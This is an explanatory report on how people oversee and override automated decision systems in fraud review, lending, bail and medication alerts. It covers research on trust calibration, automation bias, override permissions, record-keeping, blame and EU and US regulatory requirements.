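People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI, at least under easy conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four patterns over 50 trials.

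| Pattern | AI usually right when its confidence was | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | below 50% | 42% | 69% |

The researchers describe this learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into the chance that the person thinks it is right, v:

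log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. At first, participants took a stated confidence of 50% to mean that the AI had about a 65% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, they took it to mean about 13%.

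The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. By the researchers' criterion, 44% of the people who saw it failed, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other patterns. Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the AI's confidence.

Fraud analysts have much less chance to learn this way because they learn outcomes late or not at all, while the participants got an answer within seconds. The patterns were also unusually clear, since an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. A merchant should therefore correct its scores before showing them to analysts rather than rely on analysts to correct them mentally.

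### When calibrated scores still mislead

Perfectly calibrated scores can mislead a person who combines them with their own judgment. Suppose an analyst is fairly suspicious of one group of orders, which the model scores at 20%, and very suspicious of another, which it scores at 30%. If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second turn out to be fraudulent, the second group was safer even though the analyst and the model both rated it riskier. The model could still be calibrated if other orders with the same scores bring the average fraud rates to 20% and 30%.

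The AI's confidence is aligned with the person's if this never happens. Let h be the analyst's own estimate of the risk and b the model's. Alignment then requires that

P(fraud | h, b) ≤ P(fraud | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with 703 people and a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's calibrated probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by influencing which cards players saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those with a better-aligned AI switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those with the worst-aligned AI.

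These groups had seen different selections of cards, which could account for part of the gap. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the least aligned group's cards and adjusted only the AI's displayed probability, using a separate correction for each level of the player's own confidence. Better alignment seems to help, but correcting the existing AI this way raised the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points, and the evidence was strong only for players whose first guess had been right.

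Alignment might also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total loss compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. If an analyst has four levels of suspicion and the model has ten levels of risk, the analyst may need to learn the right decision separately for all 40 combinations, but with perfect alignment needs to learn only one cut-off for each level of suspicion, such as "when I am fairly suspicious, refuse if the score is above 25%".

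For H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, the researchers prove that any learning method's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to about √(H × T × log T), so having more levels of AI confidence no longer makes learning harder.

The researchers also replayed data from the card game and from four other tasks, such as spotting sarcasm. Methods that learned cut-offs had lower regret than a method that learned every combination separately, even though the alignment was imperfect. The exception was guessing people's incomes from census data, where the true probability did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence.

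The learners in these tests were algorithms, so the results show how hard the problem is but not how well people solve it. The theory also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the person decides. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that this is not true of loans.

### Better AI, less attention

A more accurate AI can make its users less careful. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications were based on an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was.

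Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, followed its advice less often and made slightly better decisions. The difference in decision quality was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, not on the interview decision alone. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and those with the perfect AI did best.

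Dell'Acqua explains the loss of attention as a reasonable response to the effort checking takes. Suppose checking an application properly is worthwhile only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A recruiter whose AI is wrong 25% of the time will check, and one whose AI is wrong 15% of the time will not. If checking always revealed the right answer, the recruiter with the worse AI would make no mistakes, while the other would be wrong 15% of the time. Real checking is less reliable, and fraud analysts who miss half the frauds they review have less to gain from extra attention.

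Dell'Acqua concludes that organisations may sometimes get better results from lower-quality AI. That would be a poor choice for most banks and merchants, because their software decides the great majority of payments without human review, and a worse model would make more mistakes on those payments. The benefit also came mainly from experienced recruiters, who did worse than novices when given the perfect AI.

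Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives or more engaging work might keep people attentive without weakening the model. A fraud team could also mix in past cases that the model got wrong and tell the analysts it does this, which would give them a reason to keep checking.

### Asking for the person's judgment first

An obvious safeguard is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that they can't copy it. Recent evidence on how well this works is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred noticeably more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Among physicians, deference was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

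In a test with radiologists, judging before seeing the AI's advice gave much less protection. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's breast-imaging recommendations by one category, enough to be wrong but still plausible. When the AI's advice came first, radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180). When they judged first, the altered advice led them to change a correct judgment to a wrong one in 33.9%. The 36.1% can include mistakes that the radiologists would have made alone, so the real benefit of judging first may be even smaller. Explanations reduced both rates, but brought no improvement in the fraud experiment.

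Recording an analyst's first judgment is useful even if it prevents few errors. It lets a bank see how often analysts change their minds after seeing the score and, once outcomes are known, whether the changes were for the better. It also provides the data on human confidence needed to realign the scores. Analysts have to read the case before answering, which should make it harder to drift into simply following the AI.

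Asking reviewers to judge every case before they see the score takes longer, because each case becomes an unaided review followed by a second look. In the fraud experiment, analysts without the score took about six seconds longer per order, excluding escalations, and escalated nearly three times as often. A team short of time could ask for a first judgment on a random sample of cases and show the score from the start on the rest. It could then compare the two groups to see whether judging first helps its analysts enough to justify the extra time.

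## Who may overrule the system, how far, and with what record

An analyst who thinks the system is wrong needs a way to override it, such as a button or a short form. The designer has to decide who can use it, how many payments an override affects, how far it can change the result, whether a colleague must agree, what the analyst must record, and how someone can undo it. Rules that make overriding harder leave more of the system's errors uncorrected, but they also keep people from replacing as many of its correct decisions with wrong ones.

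### Authority and reach

A merchant could let any analyst overrule the system on any order. The person who has read the file can then decide quickly. But an inexperienced analyst can approve a very expensive fraud, and a dishonest one can release an accomplice's order. Reserving overrides for senior staff reduces both risks but leaves small errors uncorrected, because few analysts will bother a manager about a $30 purchase.

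Permissions can also depend on the amount at stake and on whether the override approves or refuses. For example, a merchant might let junior analysts refuse any order but approve only those under $500. This prevents the most expensive mistakes but makes refusal more likely for larger orders, because a junior analyst can refuse one with a click but needs a senior colleague to approve it.

Some bank regulators require banks to state these limits explicitly. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks whose officers rate borrowers by expert judgment to specify when officers may override the rating process, to what extent, and who may do so. If a model produces the ratings, the bank must identify the staff who approve overrides.

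An override can cover one order, one customer or a whole class of payments. Suppose the system keeps refusing orders from a customer who travels constantly. If a reviewer approves each order by hand, the system will still refuse the next one. Exempting the account stops the refusals, but if a thief takes over the account, the exemption lets the thief's orders through too. An end date and a spending limit on the exemption reduce that risk.

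A new rule reaches much further. An analyst who has seen three fraudulent orders sent to one postcode can stop a real attack by blocking it, but the block can also cut off everyone who lives there. Before such a rule goes live, the merchant can run it on last month's payments and count how many honest customers it would have refused. Emergency rules should expire by default, because the analyst who wrote one may no longer be there to remove it when the attack ends.

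### Free or bounded

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast students' test scores, using either a statistical model's forecasts or their own. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentile points. Being able to adjust the forecasts also made participants more accurate, because the limit kept them close to a model that forecast better than they did. In a second experiment, participants were about as willing to use the model whether the limit was ten, five or two points, which suggests that people mainly wanted some say in the result.

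A tight limit worked well there because the participants knew nothing important that the model didn't, but a fraud analyst sometimes does. At the illustrative costs used earlier, a merchant without further information should refuse orders with a risk above 16.7%. If analysts could move the risk by at most ten percentage points, they could reverse decisions only on orders scored between 6.7% and 26.7%. An order scored at 60% would stay refused even after a convincing phone call to the cardholder, and a purchase from a stolen account scored at 1% would still go through. The limit therefore prevents large human errors but also stops analysts from correcting the model's most confident errors. Requiring stronger evidence for larger changes seems better than forbidding them.

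### A slider for credit lines

The best experiment on adding an override control comes from trade credit, in which suppliers act as lenders by letting business customers pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a credit-information company. Costello sat on its advisory board. Credit2B's neural network predicts whether a business will pay on time, and the company turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line for each customer. The study covered 428 lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers.

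On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider set to the recommended credit line. They could drag it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". An email, a webinar and a banner on the site encouraged them to do so when they had private information about a customer. The other lenders saw the recommended line as before. Neither group knew about the experiment.

The gap between the recommended credit line and the amount lent grew 18% more among lenders with the slider. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, late payments on their loans fell by 13% more than on the other lenders' loans, and fewer of their loans went to debt collectors. Their customers' average score from another credit bureau, Experian, rose by two to three points more.

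Almost all of this improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least data. The slider made no detectable difference to payment for publicly listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Payment got worse among customers that many lenders competed for. Lenders may have accepted that risk to win business, since orders rose 68% more in the slider group. The researchers couldn't check this because they couldn't break the orders down by customer. They also hadn't registered their customer groups in advance, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall result.

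Costello and colleagues conclude that discretion helps where a lender knows things the model doesn't. In a published discussion, *Technology is changing lending*, Sutherland doubts that the slider gave lenders any new discretion. Lenders without it could also depart from the recommendation, and the average gap was already above 50% before the experiment. The slider and the emails may only have reminded lenders of a freedom they already had. Sutherland also notes that the adjustments were nearly three times as large for newer customers as for longstanding ones, and appeared larger for public companies than for private ones. If lenders were using knowledge gained over years of dealing with obscure firms, the adjustments should have been larger for longstanding customers and for private companies.

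To explain the finding on newer customers, the researchers cite lenders who said they investigate a new customer thoroughly, at a time when the model has little payment history to use. The difference between public and private companies was not statistically significant. The researchers' description of the setting also suggests a third possibility. Many lenders had to attach the Credit2B report to each credit approval, and some could depart from it only with a senior manager's consent. Moving the slider changed the number on the report, so a lender could adjust the credit line and still meet the paperwork requirements.

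Information, a reminder and easier paperwork could all have contributed. A third group that received the emails but no slider would have helped separate their effects. For a bank, the result is decent evidence that a visible, convenient override can improve decisions, at least over two months, but weaker evidence about why it does.

The slider was also seriously flawed as a control because Credit2B did not save the adjustments. The researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent, and a manager who opened a report later presumably could not have told the model's number from the lender's.

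### Reasons, second signatures and undoing

A usable record keeps the model's original score and recommendation next to the person's decision, along with the model version, the time, the analyst's name and the reason. The reason is the hardest part to get right. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, advises lenders to eliminate vague codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". A specific reason, such as "Customer confirmed the order by phone" rather than "Looked fine", gives an auditor something to check and shows engineers a fact that the model lacked.

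Requiring analysts to give a reason for each override discourages careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a minute of typing, a tired analyst with a long queue will agree more often. A merchant can reduce this imbalance by also asking for a reason in a random sample of the cases where the analyst followed the system.

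The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) goes further by requiring banks to document and justify each override of a model's inputs or outputs and get approval at the appropriate level. The risk function must also review overrides by business units before they take effect. These requirements suit a credit model whose output staff adjust every few months, but they would be unworkable for an analyst who has a few minutes to review each order.

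A second signature makes sense when the stakes justify the extra time and the second person judges the case for themselves. Suppose an order has a 15% risk of fraud and goes to the better of the two reviewers from the earlier example, who misses 30% of frauds, wrongly declines 5% of honest orders and costs $4 per review. The expected cost is $14.70. If every approval also needs a second, equally good reviewer and the two make their mistakes independently, they miss only 9% of frauds but wrongly decline 9.75% of honest orders, and the expected cost falls to $13.43. If the second reviewer just agrees with the first, the expected cost rises from $14.70 to $18.11.

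If the order and the error costs are both ten times as large, two independent reviewers reduce the expected cost from $111 to about $68. A merchant should therefore require a second reviewer only for large orders, and hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second. The real saving will be smaller than calculated because two people who read the same file will still share some blind spots.

Reversing an override also means undoing its side effects. When an analyst refuses the headphones order as fraud, the merchant's software may also block the card, the device and the delivery address, and store the order as an example of fraud. A colleague who later restores the order has to remove those blocks and the stored example, or the customer's next purchase will fail too. Easy reversal keeps mistakes from lasting, but it also lets a persistent fraudster phone customer service until somebody unblocks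 the account. Showing each employee the earlier requests makes that harder.

### Who gets the blame

Reviewers are unlikely to make much use of even a well-designed control if using it puts their careers at risk. The clearest evidence that recommendations change this risk comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges already had access to a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, a new policy kept the risk calculation the same but added a recommendation against setting money bail, which a defendant must post to leave jail, when the predicted risk was low or moderate.

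Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk ones. The risk prediction could have caused some of this rise, because the policy also required judges to consider it and some had been ignoring it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off.

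A second check covered people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors. These defendants were obviously low-risk, so the risk level gave judges no new information, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, there should have been no effect. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame with its designers if the defendant commits a crime. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the court system expected of them.

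McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, put the same concern into a formal model. The recommendation acts as a default, and a person who departs from it and turns out to be wrong suffers an extra personal cost. For a fraud analyst, let D be the extra blame for approving a fraud that the system said to refuse, with C and L again the merchant's costs of a false decline and a missed fraud. The merchant wants the analyst to refuse when the risk is above

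C / (C + L)

but when the system recommends refusal, an analyst worried about blame refuses above

C / (C + L + D)

With C at $40 and L at $200, the merchant's threshold is 16.7%. If the analyst counts the blame as another $200 loss, the personal threshold is 9.1%. An analyst who has phoned the customer and now puts the risk at 12% will still refuse the order, although approving it would cost the merchant $24 on average and refusing it $35.20.

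The model also allows for extra blame when someone refuses against a recommendation to approve. In fraud review, that blame will usually be small, because nobody finds out that a refused customer was honest. But if an analyst approves a fraud against the system's advice, the resulting chargeback is attributed to them. Selective labels therefore distort incentives as well as data, pushing analysts towards refusal.

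McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two remedies. The system can recommend the cautious option less often if people are too afraid to overrule it, and it can withhold its recommendation when it is unsure, so that there is no default to depart from. They argue that hiding the risk score can also help if people read a high score as an instruction. These proposals are theoretical, and hiding the score could slow analysts down, since those in the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues worked much faster with it. A simpler step is for managers to judge an override by the evidence the analyst had at the time, because one bad outcome shows very little when even a good approval at 12% risk goes wrong about one time in eight.

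### When people override almost everything

Hospitals have the opposite problem, because doctors often override the software's warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the software warns about allergies, drug interactions, duplicate prescriptions and other risks. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than learned models, but the doctor, like the analyst, can accept the warning or override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

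Clinicians are often right to override medication alerts. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of the overrides studied were appropriate. For duplicate-drug alerts, 98% of overrides were appropriate, compared with only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a substitute because of a patient's kidney function.

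Inappropriate overrides can do real damage. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) followed 2,448 overridden drug alerts in intensive care and found that 81.6% of the overrides were appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug occurred at a rate of 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. At those rates, fewer than a fifth of the overrides accounted for more than half of that harm. Clinicians who have learned that most alerts are unimportant will sometimes dismiss one that matters, and fraud analysts who see mostly false alarms could easily do the same.

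Making alerts harder to override is risky. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly unavoidable stop for one dangerous drug combination, warfarin with a common antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the alerts in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because treatment was delayed for four patients who needed it. Removing useless alerts avoids this problem, and the kidney and duplicate-drug figures show that a hospital has to do it one type of alert at a time.

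### What to monitor

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but a manager can learn little from it alone. Two teams could each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and override 100, giving both an override rate of 10%. If 80 of the first team's overrides correct an error, 20 machine errors remain and the other 20 overrides add new human errors, for a total of 40. If only ten of the second team's overrides are right, which is what picking cases at random would achieve, the total is 180.

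A low override rate can mean that the model is excellent, that analysts have stopped checking, or that the override form is tedious, while a high rate can mean a failing model, useless alerts or overconfident staff. Setting a target makes the rate even less informative, because analysts can meet any target by overriding cases at random. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, since it may be the first sign of drift, weeks before outcomes are known.

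The share of overrides that later prove right is more informative, but approvals and refusals need different thresholds. At the illustrative costs, approving an order that the system would have refused saves $40 if the customer is honest and loses $200 if not, so these overrides save money overall only if more than 83.3% of them are right. Even an analyst who is right 80% of the time loses the merchant an average of $8 per override. Refusing orders that the system would have approved saves money overall if more than one in six of them is fraudulent.

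To check analysts' refusals, the merchant has to approve a few of the orders they want to refuse, just as it would to check the system's own refusals. FICO gives similar advice to lenders whose staff often decline applicants with good scores. A merchant could start with low-value orders.

Comparing analysts' override rates can reveal both mistakes and useful insights. If one analyst overrides 25% of recommendations and the rest override 5%, the reason may be harder cases, a misunderstanding of the score, or a fraud pattern that nobody else has noticed. Giving every analyst some random cases, as Alves and colleagues suggest, would rule out harder cases as the explanation. FICO similarly advises lenders to ask whether an underwriter who frequently overrides the score misunderstands it or is reacting to a deteriorating model.

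Planting past cases among new ones can help keep analysts attentive, and it shows how accurate they are without the wait for outcomes. The most revealing cases are those the model got wrong, since an analyst who just follows the score will fail them. A team should pool results over months before drawing conclusions about individuals. If an analyst catches ten of 20 planted frauds, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Planted cases include few of the honest customers whom the merchant refused, because they come only from orders whose outcome somebody learned.

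### What EU law and US guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives overseers of high-risk systems the power to override but leaves most of the design open. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider (the company that supplies the system) either builds in the oversight measures or identifies measures for the organisation that uses the system. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. The article contains nothing about reason codes or limits on the size of an override.

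The EU AI Act requires a second person only when a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, produces a match. At least two competent people must verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the article for putting the duty on providers, because automation bias also depends on the design and the work setting. The provider can use the manual to warn about over-reliance, but the bank decides how long the review queue is and whom to blame for mistakes.

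These duties do not apply yet. Amendments published on EUR-Lex in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

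Most payment-fraud systems will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Under non-binding draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, this exception applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main intended purpose, so a lender can't escape the rules by adding a fraud check to a credit score (DLA Piper, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems*, 2026). The guidelines also exclude money-laundering checks from the exception, but those systems are often outside the category anyway because they don't assess creditworthiness.

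Insurers get no such exception for AI that prices life and health insurance. William Fry notes that this AI remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is a separate system with its own purpose.

In the United States, bank regulators have removed their explicit advice on overrides. Their 2011 guidance (reproduced in FDIC, 2024) called for banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides perform. It said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means the model needs revision. This advice was sound because it considered both the rate of overrides and their outcomes.

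The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text has no passage on overrides. It still recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, listening to users' feedback and keeping documentation that helps to track exceptions, so a bank could reasonably keep its override log for those reasons. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the regulators withdrew that day, including 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

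The revised guidance is weaker and narrower in other ways. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes simple rule-based software, which seems to include many hand-written fraud rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that lets a language-model agent close fraud alerts has to decide for itself who may overrule the agent and what record to keep.

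## Whether human overrides improve decisions

An override helps only if the person's decision turns out better than the system's would have, but nobody sees both outcomes for the same case. Comparing overall results can also mislead, because someone who overrules a system may disagree about which cases are risky or just want to be more cautious. The clearest evidence comes from bail decisions, because some courts assign cases to judges almost at random.

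### Telling skill apart from strictness

Suppose a bail algorithm recommends releasing 90 of every 100 defendants, and a judge releases only 80. The invented figures below show how many of those released would commit misconduct (miss a hearing or get arrested again).

| | Released | Misconduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 12 | 15.0% |
| Algorithm at its own cut-off | 90 | 14 | 15.6% |
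| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |

The judge's misconduct rate in the first two rows is slightly lower than the algorithm's, but anyone could get a lower rate by following the algorithm's ranking and detaining ten more of the riskiest people, which takes no skill at prediction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If the algorithm also released only 80 people, as in the third row, ten of them would commit misconduct. The judge released the same number with two more cases of misconduct, so the difference comes from whom the judge chose to release rather than from strictness.

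The judge detained some of the algorithm's 80 safest defendants, so the data don't show how many of the 80 would have committed misconduct if all had been released. This is the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing number from the decisions of other judges. When a court assigns cases almost at random, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that judges who release 80% of the algorithm's safest group see a misconduct rate of 11.5%, and judges who release 90% of the same group see 12%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated rate of 12.5%, or ten of the 80, if everyone in the group had been released. The researchers repeat this for other cut-offs to get a benchmark for each judge's release rate.

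Usually little extrapolation is needed, because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Near-random assignment matters far more, because without it the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in detention, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

### Bail judges against their algorithm

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system based on factors such as age and previous arrests. Judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. They overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

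At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% did no better than releasing the same share of defendants at random, though with a standard error of 14 percentage points, the true figure could plausibly be between about 42% and 97%.

These results also suggest that the judges often detained the wrong people. They released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, the rate would have been an estimated 14.7%. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The 9% is rough, since an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% changes it by about six points. But even at 20%, near the top of the plausible range, the detained defendants would have been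 only slightly riskier than the released ones.

The researchers got similar results when they looked only at missed hearings, only at new arrests or only at violent crime. These checks matter because judges may have aims that the overall misconduct rate does not measure, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants miss hearings. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The law in this city also allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so their official goal is unusually clear.

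Luck is a more serious problem when rating individual judges. They handled about 600 cases each on average, which gives a judge's misconduct rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The study therefore reports the share of judges who beat the algorithm without naming them. Still, the differences between judges persisted. If a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the rate in later cases was 0.69 points above it on average.

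### What set the best judges apart

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. To study what they did differently, the researchers split all the judges into two groups, classifying a judge as high-skill if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This generous definition includes more than the best 10%. Overrides by high-skill judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 points on average, while overrides by low-skill judges raised it by 3.5 points.

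High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict skill. Only a background in law enforcement did, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges used the algorithm's inputs, such as previous arrests, in nearly the same way, but differed in how they used other information. The researchers trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, and the two models performed about equally well. High-skill judges did better than their model, so the other information they used must have helped. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs, which means they would have made better decisions by consistently weighing the algorithm's inputs the way they usually did.

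Some of this inconsistency came from events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After low-skill judges heard the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. Low-skill judges were also harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct well. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on demographic factors such as race.

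High-skill judges may have prevented misconduct as well as predicted it. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If these measures work, some of the judges' advantage came from changing how defendants behaved. A fraud analyst who asks for a code from the customer's phone before approving an order would get a similar advantage without being better at spotting fraud from the file.

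*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the evidence on the best judges as only suggestive because the sample of judges is small. The evidence that overrides do harm on average is stronger than the evidence on why there are exceptions.

### Loan officers who overrule an AI

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The officers talk to each applicant online for half an hour, so they should learn more than a judge who reads a report. The company had let an AI decide every application since 2021, but brought people back in mid-2023 because the AI was rejecting too many risky borrowers. A regulatory cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge them enough. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, and an officer makes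 the final decision after the meeting.

The researchers analysed about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended denying 61% of them. Officers also lent more than the AI proposed (about 162,000 yuan on average instead of 127,000), for longer (25 months instead of 17) and at a lower interest rate (14.5% instead of about 18%).

To value these changes, the researchers took the profit on each loan, subtracted an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned from the same borrower, and divided the result by the amount lent. For example, if a loan of 100,000 yuan earned 8,000 and the AI's terms would have earned 8,500, the officer's contribution was −0.5%. The average across the whole sample was also −0.5%. The median was almost exactly zero, and officers increased profit on 52% of loans. The average was negative because the largest losses were much bigger than the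 largest gains.

Officers did better when they used soft information, meaning facts that are hard to reduce to data. One officer noted that a borrower had a court case pending but was the plaintiff. Another recorded that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. The table compares the officers' contribution on loans with a given feature to their contribution on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

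| Feature of the loan or decision | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comments mention family support | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Comments are long | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Last working hour on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
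| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer has little experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |

These are correlations, so the time of day may matter partly because officers decide different applications at different times. But the comparisons control for lasting differences between officers, so they don't just show that good officers write longer comments.

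How officers were paid also seems to have affected their decisions. In July 2024 the company began weighing the default rate of an officer's past loans equally with the number of approvals when setting pay. After that, soft information became more valuable, and the effects of hometown ties and Friday afternoons were no longer statistically significant. The performance penalties for complex loans and fatigue grew, perhaps because officers had to think harder about each case. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the same time may explain these results.

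The average of −0.5% does not show whether the company should have followed the AI's denials. The AI proposes an amount and a rate even when it recommends denial, and the researchers compared the officer's terms with those proposed terms rather than with not lending. The loans in the sample earned about 13,150 yuan each on average before staff costs, so approving many of the loans that the AI recommended denying may well have been better than refusing them, although they earned less than the rest. The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher interest rates and repaid just as reliably, which probably makes the AI look better than it was.

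A second gap is that the sample contains only approved loans, so the study measures only overrides in which an officer approved someone the AI would have refused. If an officer refused someone the AI would have accepted, the researchers couldn't tell whether this avoided a default or turned away a good customer.

Discretion did better in Costello and colleagues' trade-credit experiment, where late payments fell more among the lenders who had the slider.

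### Removing the person, or giving a banker the final say

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes an experiment in which one of the ten largest US car lenders removed people from the decision on half of its applications. The lender randomly assigned about two million applications to either an automated system or human underwriters, which led to about 140,000 loans. The automated loans were 10.2% more profitable (a gain of 2.7 percentage points) and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

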